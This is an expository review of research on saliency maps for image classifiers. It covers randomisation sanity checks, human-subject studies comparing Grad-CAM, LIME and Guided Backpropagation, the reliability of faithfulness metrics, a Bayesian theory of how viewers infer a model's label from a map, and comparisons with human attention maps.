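When the network's weights were randomised, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when the network was entirely random. For a network trained to estimate children's age from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights. An early version of the paper described Guided Backpropagation as completely invariant to the randomisation, but a correction on the code page *sanity checks saliency* withdraws that claim.

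With Integrated Gradients, the bird's shape remained visible after several rounds of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer who sees only the bird's outline would miss this change.

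In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

The maps that barely changed look much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and involves no model. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues worked through a tiny network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

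$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with random weights as well as learned ones. The researchers suggest only tentatively that the same holds for networks with many layers.

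When a method multiplies the gradient by the image, a digit on a black background shows up in the map even if the gradient is random, because black pixels have the value zero and so the background stays blank.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can favour methods that produce compelling maps but are insensitive to the model. They warned that someone who treats highlighted edges as an explanation risks confirmation bias, because the edges often fall on parts of the object that seem relevant. They did not test viewers, but inferred this risk from the maps.

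Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, since new weights would give new speckle. Failing may also be weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the images. The study used purpose-built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. When a picture contains a single object, a map of the object may look much the same whether it comes from the model or from the edges in the picture.

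### Equal ratings, unequal performance

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared what people say about saliency maps, how well they perform with them, and how the maps score on mathematical metrics. They recruited graduates in information or communication technology and assigned each to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. The analysis covers 166 participants, about half of whom had never used saliency maps.

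Each participant worked through 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with saliency maps from ResNet50 and estimated what percentage of that class's images the network classifies correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs, shown without maps, the network would get right. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust on five-point scales.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
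|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
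| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Share of the map's score inside a box around the object | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Insertion is the reverse of deletion. It starts from a blurred picture, restores the pixels the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the class score rises. Monotonicity measures whether the score rises in step with the map's values as pixels return.

The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. The study was too small to rule out slight differences, but a gap in satisfaction of more than about a third of a point between Grad-CAM and either other method is unlikely. However, people with Grad-CAM estimated the network's accuracy better than either other group, and they made fewer wrong predictions about single photographs than people with LIME. They also made fewer than people with Guided Backpropagation, but that difference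 could be due to chance.

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics. Grad-CAM led on insertion and on one measure of how concise a map is, while Guided Backpropagation led on another. LIME came first for stability when the image changes slightly. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that Guided Backpropagation would win on ratings and performance because they expected human vision to favour edges over surfaces, but it won on neither.

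The ratings in Kares and colleagues' study were so similar across methods that they did not show which maps helped people more. This may be because each participant saw only one method and had nothing to compare it with. In an earlier study by Khadivpour and colleagues, people who ranked the methods preferred Grad-CAM to LIME.

The advantage of Grad-CAM is small, and its cause is uncertain. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none behind it. All groups saw the original photograph above the map, but people with Grad-CAM could match the two more easily. Random guessing would give 50% wrong predictions, so the 37 to 40% in the study is a modest improvement. The study had no group without maps, so part of this improvement may come from looking at the photographs alone.

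Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well on a metric. Of 21 combinations of method and metric, 12 showed a significant link, but only five of these went in the expected direction. With LIME, for example, people made larger errors on classes whose maps had better insertion scores. The analysis covered only 12 classes, each represented by three maps, and accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. A few unusual classes could therefore have produced many of the significant links.

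### Learning to predict the model

Usefulness is easier to judge when some participants see no maps. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, included a group without maps in their forward simulation experiments with 1,150 crowd workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps. Maps could therefore help only if participants learned a rule from them.

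The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had studied $K$ images with maps by the accuracy of people who had studied the same images without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

A single utility score combined the results of the three rounds, and a value above 1 means that the maps helped. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without the model.

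Participants predicted a network's output in three tasks. The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by their background, the second distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape, and the third, ResNet50, distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the model was wrong on half the images, so participants who simply named the animal would predict its output correctly only half the time.

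| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers parts and records the effect) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, computed without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

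With the huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps got 84% of the final predictions right, compared with 63% of those who had seen no maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. A map that marks the background can therefore help people predict what this model will do.

On the leaves the gains were smaller, and plain gradient maps were among the most useful, though they had been among the least useful for the huskies. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which regions influenced the model but not which features of those regions it used. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model uses their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The fox result comes from a single pair of classes,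 so it doesn't show that maps are useless for ImageNet in general.

Deletion scores did not predict usefulness. On the huskies and leaves, the methods that helped people least were among the most faithful by this measure, and the overall relation was weak or slightly negative. Colin and colleagues warn that developers who focus too heavily on faithfulness may produce less useful maps. That conclusion goes further than the data, which cover only six methods per task. The methods also differ in how sharp, sparse and cluttered their maps look. For the huskies, simpler maps were more useful, so a faithful method may have done badly because its maps were hard to read.

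### How far to trust the metrics

A weak link between a faithfulness metric and human performance can also mean that the metric is poor. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, assessed such metrics as psychologists assess a questionnaire. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on a small convolutional network and treated each image as a judge who ranks the methods by faithfulness. If the metric is reliable, the judges should mostly agree. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

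$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random.

Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics could be unreliable for individual maps and sensitive to details of the calculation, and that different metrics did not measure the same thing. A metric may therefore rank methods consistently when averaged over thousands of images but still be uninformative about a single map. This weakens Kares and colleagues' analysis by class, in which each average covered only three maps.

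The ranking of methods by deletion score depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this for both ResNet50 and a vision transformer when they compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images, filling the removed pixels with black, average colours, noise and several other replacements.

They prove that this happens even with a model that just multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best map ranks pixels by weight times value, as Integrated Gradients does with a black starting image. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best map ranks pixels by weight alone, as the plain gradient does. A dark pixel with a large weight is therefore unimportant by the first test but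 important by the second.

The result in the husky example is just as fragile. Suppose the software fills each removed region with that region's average colour. The snow stays white, so removing a snow region now lowers the score by only 0.02, while removing a dog region still lowers it by 0.05. The dog map then has a lower average score than the snow map, 0.82 compared with 0.84, so it appears slightly more faithful, although the model and both maps are unchanged.

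The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the score came from images very unlike those in the training data. No method they tested for filling in the hidden parts of an image both removed the information and left the image looking normal.

Whether Guided Backpropagation appears faithful depends on the test. It had the best deletion score in Kares and colleagues' comparison, which filled deleted pixels with black. It failed the original randomisation test but passed the revised one. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps hardly depend on which class they are meant to explain, which gives auditors good reason to hesitate.

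Scores for how well a map overlaps the labelled object are no more stable. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, represented the same object as a filled region, an outline, a box or a point. They compared these targets with maps from four methods, using either the maps' full range of scores or only the region above a threshold. They then compared how the two approaches ranked the combinations of method and target. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.67 for simple drawn shapes but −0.17 for chest scans. Switching approach also changed which target best matched a method's maps for one to three of the four methods, depending on the dataset.

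This may help explain conflicting results about whether overlap predicts human performance. Kares and colleagues found that it did for two of their three methods, but the HIVE experiments and a study by Nguyen and colleagues found that overlap was a poor predictor of how well people judge a model's predictions. Karagoz and colleagues stress that a high overlap score does not establish that a map is faithful or useful.

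### Setting the correctness by hand

Researchers can avoid the unreliable metrics by building explanations whose correctness they already know. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 participants, but they used time series instead of photographs and simulated decisions instead of a real model.

Participants saw a wavy curve and predicted whether an AI would assign it to class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, which was hidden among random ones of similar size. A heatmap marked a stretch of the curve as important but didn't show whether it held a peak or a valley, so people couldn't tell the class from the heatmap alone. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

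For one group, the heatmap covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still overlapped with that stretch. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, so differences in appearance could not explain the results, as they might in a comparison of Grad-CAM with LIME.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
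|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People shown heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap predicted significantly worse than people shown fully correct ones. Lowering the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because performance was already close to chance. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so small differences in faithfulness, such as those between competing methods, may make no difference to people, though the experiment doesn't rule out an effect.

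Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some participants. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the badly shifted ones misled people or merely failed to help.

The study did not test a situation like the husky example. Its simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was faithful to the AI also showed the real difference between the classes. People may not learn as easily from a faithful map of a flawed model.

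The participants' own impressions were a poor guide to how much they had learned from the heatmaps. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although both groups predicted little better than chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with performance when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but in most cases barely correlated with it when they were not.

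## How do people infer a model's decision from a map?

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, and the viewer has to infer what the model decided. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical account of how people do this. Before seeing a map, people expect the classifier to label a photograph as they would, which is called belief projection. They then compare the map with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose imagined map it most resembles.

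The idea that people start by expecting a model to decide as they would comes from research on how people understand each other. People who know little about a stranger's preferences tend to predict them from their own, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that people also treat computers as social agents. In one of their trials, participants had to say whether a classifier had labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill". Without a saliency map they leaned towards "toaster", but with one they became confident, correctly, that the label was "quill".

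### From two similarities to a probability

The theory uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

$$P(c \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{P(c \mid \mathbf{x})\;p(\mathbf{e} \mid \mathbf{x}, c)}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid \mathbf{x})\;p(\mathbf{e} \mid \mathbf{x}, k)}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the photograph, $\mathbf{e}$ is the map and $c$ is a class, such as "toaster". The prior $P(c \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the probability the viewer assigns, before seeing the map, to the classifier outputting $c$. The likelihood $p(\mathbf{e} \mid \mathbf{x}, c)$ measures how readily she would have given this map as her own explanation for $c$. The posterior, on the left, is the probability she assigns to $c$ after seeing the map. The denominator sums over all the available classes, $k$, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

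The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to the viewer's own:

$$p(\mathbf{e} \mid \mathbf{x}, c) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}[\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}^P])\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{e}^P$ stands for the map a person would draw for class $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between the two maps, from 0 to 1. The positive parameter $\lambda$ sets how steeply the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike, and it is the only number the researchers fitted to people's answers. They took the exponential shape from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's tendency to generalize from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

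For similarity the researchers used the cosine measure:

$$\mathrm{sim}[\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}^P] = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,e_i^P}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^P)^2}}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_i^P$ are the values of the two maps at pixel $i$. A pixel adds to the top line only if both maps mark it, and the bottom line corrects for how much each map marks in total. Two maps with the same pattern score 1, and two maps with no marked pixel in common score 0.

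As an example with invented numbers, suppose a viewer initially thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the classifier will label the image "toaster". She then sees a map that has a similarity of 0.2 to the one she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a quill, and $\lambda$ is 4.

| Label | Prior | Similarity | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
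| Toaster | 0.7 | 0.2 | $4e^{-3.2} = 0.163$ | 0.114 | 0.17 |
| Quill | 0.3 | 0.8 | $4e^{-0.8} = 1.797$ | 0.539 | 0.83 |

The likelihood can exceed 1 because it is a density, and only its relative size matters. The viewer's belief in "toaster" falls from 0.7 to about 0.17.

With two labels, dividing one posterior by the other gives a simpler form. Write $s_T$ and $s_Q$ for the similarities to the viewer's toaster map and quill map:

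$$\frac{P(T \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{e})}{P(Q \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{e})} = \frac{P(T \mid \mathbf{x})}{P(Q \mid \mathbf{x})}\; e^{\lambda (s_T - s_Q)}$$

The map affects the viewer's guess only through the difference between its similarities to her own two maps. If it resembles both equally, her guess does not change.

### The experiment with 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs that ResNet-50 had classified, 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels the network had given each photograph. One was the true label, and the other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network was right, a class it often confuses with the true one. After exclusions, 41 people did this without maps, and their average answers served as the prior for each photograph. Another 46 people did it with maps.

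To estimate the likelihood, the researchers had other participants draw the maps on a blurred copy of each photograph. Of these participants, 65 enclosed the region for the true label and 72 enclosed the region for the alternative. The researchers averaged the drawings for each photograph and label.

People without maps expected the network to give the true label in 73% of trials, although it did so for only about a third of the photographs. Maps helped them mainly where the network was wrong. The percentages below, for correct predictions of the network's label, follow from the regression coefficients in the paper:

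| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| People without maps | 33% | 86% |
| People with maps | 47% | 83% |
| The theory's prediction for people with maps | 45% | 84% |

The calculation comes close to people's answers in both columns, even though it takes no account of whether the network was right. Across individual photographs, the predicted and observed shares of correct answers had a rank correlation of 0.86. The maps varied greatly in quality, and for 33 of the 89 photographs, people who saw the map predicted the network's decision less accurately than people who did not. The theory also accounted for these cases.

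The correlation probably makes the theory look stronger than it is, because the prior consists of real people's answers to the same photographs. Those answers already separate photographs where 86% of predictions were correct from photographs where 33% were, so a calculation that ignored the map would also correlate well with the results. The researchers also had not planned the correlation in advance.

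Comparisons with reduced versions of the theory are more informative, and the researchers registered these before collecting the data. They fitted each version to 88 photographs, used it to predict the result for the remaining one, and repeated this until they had left out each photograph once.

| Version | Added error compared with the full theory (mean squared error, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
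| Ignores the map and uses only the prior | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
| Replaces cosine similarity with the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
| Replaces the exponential with a symmetrical curve (a beta distribution) | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

The symmetrical curve treats a map very like one's own the same as a map very unlike it. That version did no better than ignoring the map, which is good evidence that people favour a label more the closer the map is to their own. The evidence for the cosine measure is weaker, because the cruder pixel-by-pixel comparison kept about two thirds of the improvement over the prior. People do compare maps, but the data do not show which formula best describes how.

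### Bayesian Teaching

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reported the same lopsided effect in an earlier and larger experiment. Bayesian Teaching treats an explanation as a lesson and chooses examples by predicting what a learner will conclude from them. In this experiment, a modified ResNet-50 stood in for the learner. For each photograph, the method selected four training images, two from each candidate class, that would lead the ResNet-50 to the label the classifier had given.

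The same idea applied to pixels yields a saliency map, and the procedure is mathematically equivalent to RISE. The researchers averaged 1,000 random masks $m_i$, weighting each by $g_i$, the probability that the network still gave the label under that mask:

$$\text{map} \approx \frac{\sum_i g_i\,m_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

In a picture of seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one of them may be enough for the model to give the label "goldfish", and the average of such masks highlights all seven. The 2022 experiment used the same kind of map.

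In the study, 631 crowd workers each predicted the classifier's label for 150 photographs, choosing between two classes. The classifier was right on 50 and wrong on 100. Participants learned at the start that "the robot" sometimes makes mistakes, but they got no feedback. Across 15 versions of the task, the researchers varied whether people saw class names, example images and maps. The table compares the 76 people who saw only the photograph and the class names with the 66 who also saw maps and well-chosen examples. The first two rows show imaginary participants.

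| | Correct when classifier right | Correct when classifier wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the true label | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| People without explanations | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| People with maps and examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people behaved most like the participant who always gives the true label. Belief projection also showed in which photographs people got wrong. Seven raters had scored how familiar each pair of classes was. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes, as you would expect if they assumed that what was easy for them was easy for the classifier. Maps weakened both tendencies.

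The table combines maps with examples, but the study also measured their effects separately. Across all versions, maps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and by about 0.57 when it was right. Compared with randomly chosen examples, well-chosen ones helped people predict the classifier when it was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong.

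A map can help when, for example, a classifier has labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". In one such case, the map put more weight on the weathervane, a thin upright shape, than on the building. A viewer who knows what barns and flagpoles look like can take this as a hint about the label. Maps may also mark regions typical of neither class, and the researchers suggest that this makes people consider whether the model made a mistake.

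Part of the improvement is greater suspicion of the classifier. One of the two options was always the true label, so anyone who chooses it less often will correctly predict more of the classifier's mistakes and fewer of its correct answers. People with explanations gained 11.4 percentage points on the mistakes and lost 6.4 on the correct answers. Suspicion alone would have moved the two rates in opposite directions by similar amounts, so people also seem to have become a little better at telling mistakes from correct answers.

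Whether the explanations help overall depends on how often the classifier errs. At these rates, they would lower people's overall performance for any classifier wrong on fewer than about 36% of the images. For a classifier wrong on 10%, people would make four to five more errors per hundred predictions. This assumes that people would react to a better classifier in the same way, which the study did not test.

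In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with standard images and with natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Maps and examples both helped people catch errors, and maps helped more. The two benefits were not additive when people saw both together.

### Why a familiar-looking map persuades

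The formula has no term for faithfulness. Suppose the classifier had in fact chosen "toaster", but a faulty method drew a map that marks the quill. The viewer's belief in "toaster" would fall to 0.17 just as before, and this time she would be wrong. A map like the one she would draw for a label raises her belief that the model chose that label, whether or not the map shows what the model used. This is a problem for methods such as Guided Backpropagation, whose maps can trace an object's edges even for an untrained network, because a traced object is close to what many people would draw.

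Yang and colleagues did not test this consequence of the theory, since they used one method throughout and did not vary how faithful its maps were. Their participants also guessed which label the network had given, whereas in practice people often know the label and want to know whether it is correct. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) gives a hypothetical case of the first kind of error, in which a model labels a picture "grass" but its map covers a beagle well enough for the viewer to conclude that the model answered "beagle".

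The closest evidence from images on how maps affect beliefs about a model's correctness concerns maps that do not match human reasoning. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. People who got the less meaningful explanations underestimated the system's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. A poor match can therefore lead people to underrate a model. This does not show that a good match leads people to overrate one, because those who saw sensible explanations might have judged the accuracy about right.

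### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave the name "explanation confirmation bias" to people's suspected tendency to judge an explanation by whether it matches the one they expected. Ordinary confirmation bias starts from a view about the answer, such as "this is a wolf", whereas explanation confirmation bias starts from a view about the reasons, such as "a wolf is recognised by its muzzle". Someone with that view approves of any map that marks the muzzle.

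Their experiment used text. A language model called BERT answered questions about short passages, and coloured highlighting showed which words had mattered. Some of the 136 participants saw highlights computed from the model using Integrated Gradients or another gradient-based method. Others saw highlights made by people who had answered the same questions. The researchers told everyone that the highlights came from an AI. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

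People found the human highlights clearly more helpful, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale compared with Integrated Gradients. They also rated their quality higher, but only when the answer was correct. Yet the highest share of correct judgements came from the group with the least-liked highlights:

| Highlighting | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 97 of 120 |
| Made by people | 92 of 128 |
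| None | 95 of 120 |

These differences could be due to chance. Across the study, participants who trusted the AI more performed worse (a correlation of −0.38), but this was bound to happen because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Pafla and colleagues infer the bias from the preference for human highlights, which suggests that participants agreed on which words should be marked. They say they noticed the same bias in themselves while preparing the study, as they were disappointed whenever the software marked words they would not have chosen. However, they never asked participants which words they would have highlighted. Another group saw only the sentence with the answer highlighted, and found this about as helpful as the human version, so people may simply have liked highlights that led them straight to what they needed to check.

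Related evidence comes from *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (Morrison, Shin and colleagues, 2023), in which people judged building damage in satellite images with help from an AI and explanations written by humans. According to Pafla and colleagues, participants' comments showed that explanations reassured them when they supported the participants' own assessment, whether or not that assessment was correct. Morrison and colleagues also found that causal explanations could lead people to invent wrong reasons when the AI's assessment was right but it had marked the wrong place. It is hard to tell from the comments whether participants agreed with the AI's answer or with the reasons given for it.

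It is debatable whether judging a map by one's own explanation is a bias. If the map is faithful and the model works much as a person does, comparing the map with that explanation is a sensible way to infer what the model decided, and Yang and colleagues describe this inference with the standard rule for rationally updating beliefs. Viewers make an error when they give a match too much weight, for example by taking it as proof that an unfaithful map is accurate or that a wrong label is right.

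To show this for images, an experimenter would have to ensure that the match doesn't indicate whether the prediction is right. Pafla and colleagues recommend pairing good and bad explanations equally often with right and wrong predictions. People who still accept more predictions when the map looks right to them would be relying on a worthless signal. To rule out ordinary confirmation bias, the experimenter would also need to record each person's own label before showing them the model's.

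Having each participant draw a map would solve a further problem. Maps that mark the object also tend to look tidier, so people may prefer them for reasons unrelated to their expectations. But people draw different maps. A map that marks a wolf's muzzle matches the drawing of someone who identifies wolves by the face, but not the drawing of someone who identifies them by the tail. If the first person believes the prediction more readily than the second, the look of the map cannot be the reason, because both saw the same one.

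The researchers would also have to know what the model uses. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of video recognition, points out that an explanation can be truthful without being meaningful, and vice versa. Baer and colleagues controlled for this by building the decision rule themselves, and they note that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. But they deliberately used wavy curves that people have no visual intuitions about, so participants had no expectation of what the heatmap should show. An image version would need an equally controlled rule, but with objects that people already have ideas about.

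### Where the theory stops

With only two labels, the sum in Bayes' rule has two terms, and the researchers can collect drawings for both. But ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes, and outside the laboratory viewers have to think of the alternatives themselves. The theory does not cover which labels would occur to them.

A choice between two labels also can't capture a viewer's suspicion that the model is doing something odd. Suppose she has to guess whether a classifier called a husky on snow "husky" or "wolf". She would draw a map of the animal for either label. A map of the snow resembles neither drawing and a map of the muzzle resembles both, so in each case the difference in similarity is close to zero and the formula leaves her guess unchanged. A real viewer might well take the snow map as a warning and lose confidence in the model generally, but the formula can only shift her guess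 from one label to the other.

Because both the prior and the drawings are averages over people, the theory predicts what share of a group will choose a label, not what one person will choose. The drawings also show more agreement than there really was, because the researchers excluded participants whose drawings strayed too far from the group's average, assuming they weren't paying attention. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew regions for the true label. Applying the stricter limit the researchers had planned beforehand removes 82% of the 160 and gives the same correlation of 0.86. Some of those excluded may have been attentive people with unusual ideas about what matters.

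The instructions for the drawings also differed. People were asked to enclose the object for the true label, but the regions they believed "the robot attended to" for the alternative. Only the second drawing is a guess at an explanation. The first outlines the object, so the match between a map and "one's own explanation" partly measures how well the map covers the object.

Cosine similarity misses some differences that people notice. If an object fills 100 cells, a map that highlights half the object and a map that highlights the whole object plus 100 cells of background both score 0.71 against its outline, but Zhao and colleagues' participants accepted the second kind more readily. The theory also doesn't account for how a map is drawn, which affected the participants' judgements. The display may matter less for predicting a label, since the 2021 study found no significant difference between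 maps that use colours and maps that blur the unimportant parts.

Another limit is that the maps show where the evidence is but not what it consists of, as with the fox ears in Colin and colleagues' study. The same is true of the maps people draw, so two people with different reasons for a label can draw identical maps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that participants with maps predicted a network's output correctly in only 60.7% of cases, and cautions that maps may even draw attention away from properties of the whole picture, such as contrast and lighting. A viewer who expects the classifier to fail because the picture is too dark cannot draw that reason as a region, so the theory cannot represent it.

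More recent theories of this kind, *CoAX* (2026) and *Rules or Weights?* (2026), model how people predict an AI's output for cases described by a list of attributes rather than shown as images. *CoAX* starts from the reasoning strategies that people reported in a preliminary study, and *Rules or Weights?* also covers a task in which people change an attribute to get a different prediction. A similar theory for images would have to capture both which region people think the model uses and what they think it sees there.

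## How far do people and models use different parts of an image?

Belief projection would do little harm if image models relied on the same parts of a photograph as people. Researchers test whether they do by comparing saliency maps with human attention maps, which score each region by how much people looked at it, drew around it or clicked on it. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues reviewed these comparisons in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) and found that the similarity is usually quite low.

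Low similarity between human attention maps and saliency maps can have at least three causes. The model may rely on regions that people consider irrelevant, the saliency method may misrepresent the model, or people may be wrong about which regions they need. A human attention map depends on how researchers collected it, but it looks like a record of fact, so the third cause is easy to overlook.

### Measuring which regions people use

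| Measure | What people do | How it can distort the map |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | Classify the picture while a camera tracks their eyes | Adds faces, eye-catching objects and the centre of the picture, and omits whatever they took in at first glance |
| Gaze-pointing | Classify the picture and deliberately look at the relevant parts | Still includes some distractions |
| Drawing | Outline the region they consider relevant | Tends to follow the object and omit surroundings that may have helped |
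| Deblurring | Rub a blurred picture until they can answer a question about it | Includes surroundings, because people have to search for the details |
| Ranking pieces | Put ready-made pieces of the picture in order of relevance | Puts the pieces of the object first |
| Clicking games | Reveal parts of the picture to a partner who has to name the object | Favours parts that the partner recognises quickly |

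People can recognise a kitchen or a beach without moving their eyes, and they also look at places where an object might have been but wasn't. Eye tracking is therefore an imperfect measure of which parts of an image people use, although it seems the most direct. Asking people to outline the parts they used avoids these problems, but it assumes that they know what they used. Someone who outlines a lighthouse may not realise that the coastline helped them recognise it.

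Müller and colleagues had the same 25 people produce maps by spontaneous gaze, gaze-pointing and drawing. The 60 photographs showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) or landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). The researchers compared each human map with a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-152, a convolutional network that they had trained on photographs of scenes. They kept the highest-scoring 5% of each map and measured the overlap between the two regions, $A$ and $B$, with the Dice score:

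$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Because both regions are the same size, the score is the share of one region that lies inside the other. Two random sets of pixels would score about 0.05.

For objects, the drawings matched Grad-CAM best, so researchers who study objects can report more agreement between people and networks by asking for drawings than by tracking eyes. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze matched Grad-CAM worst, and for landscapes all three measures matched it equally poorly.

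Some of the disagreements came from people and some from Grad-CAM. People looked at boats near a lighthouse. Grad-CAM marked a car near a lighthouse in a city and missed a lighthouse in the snow entirely. It also tended to mark the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, while people chose the more distinctive top.

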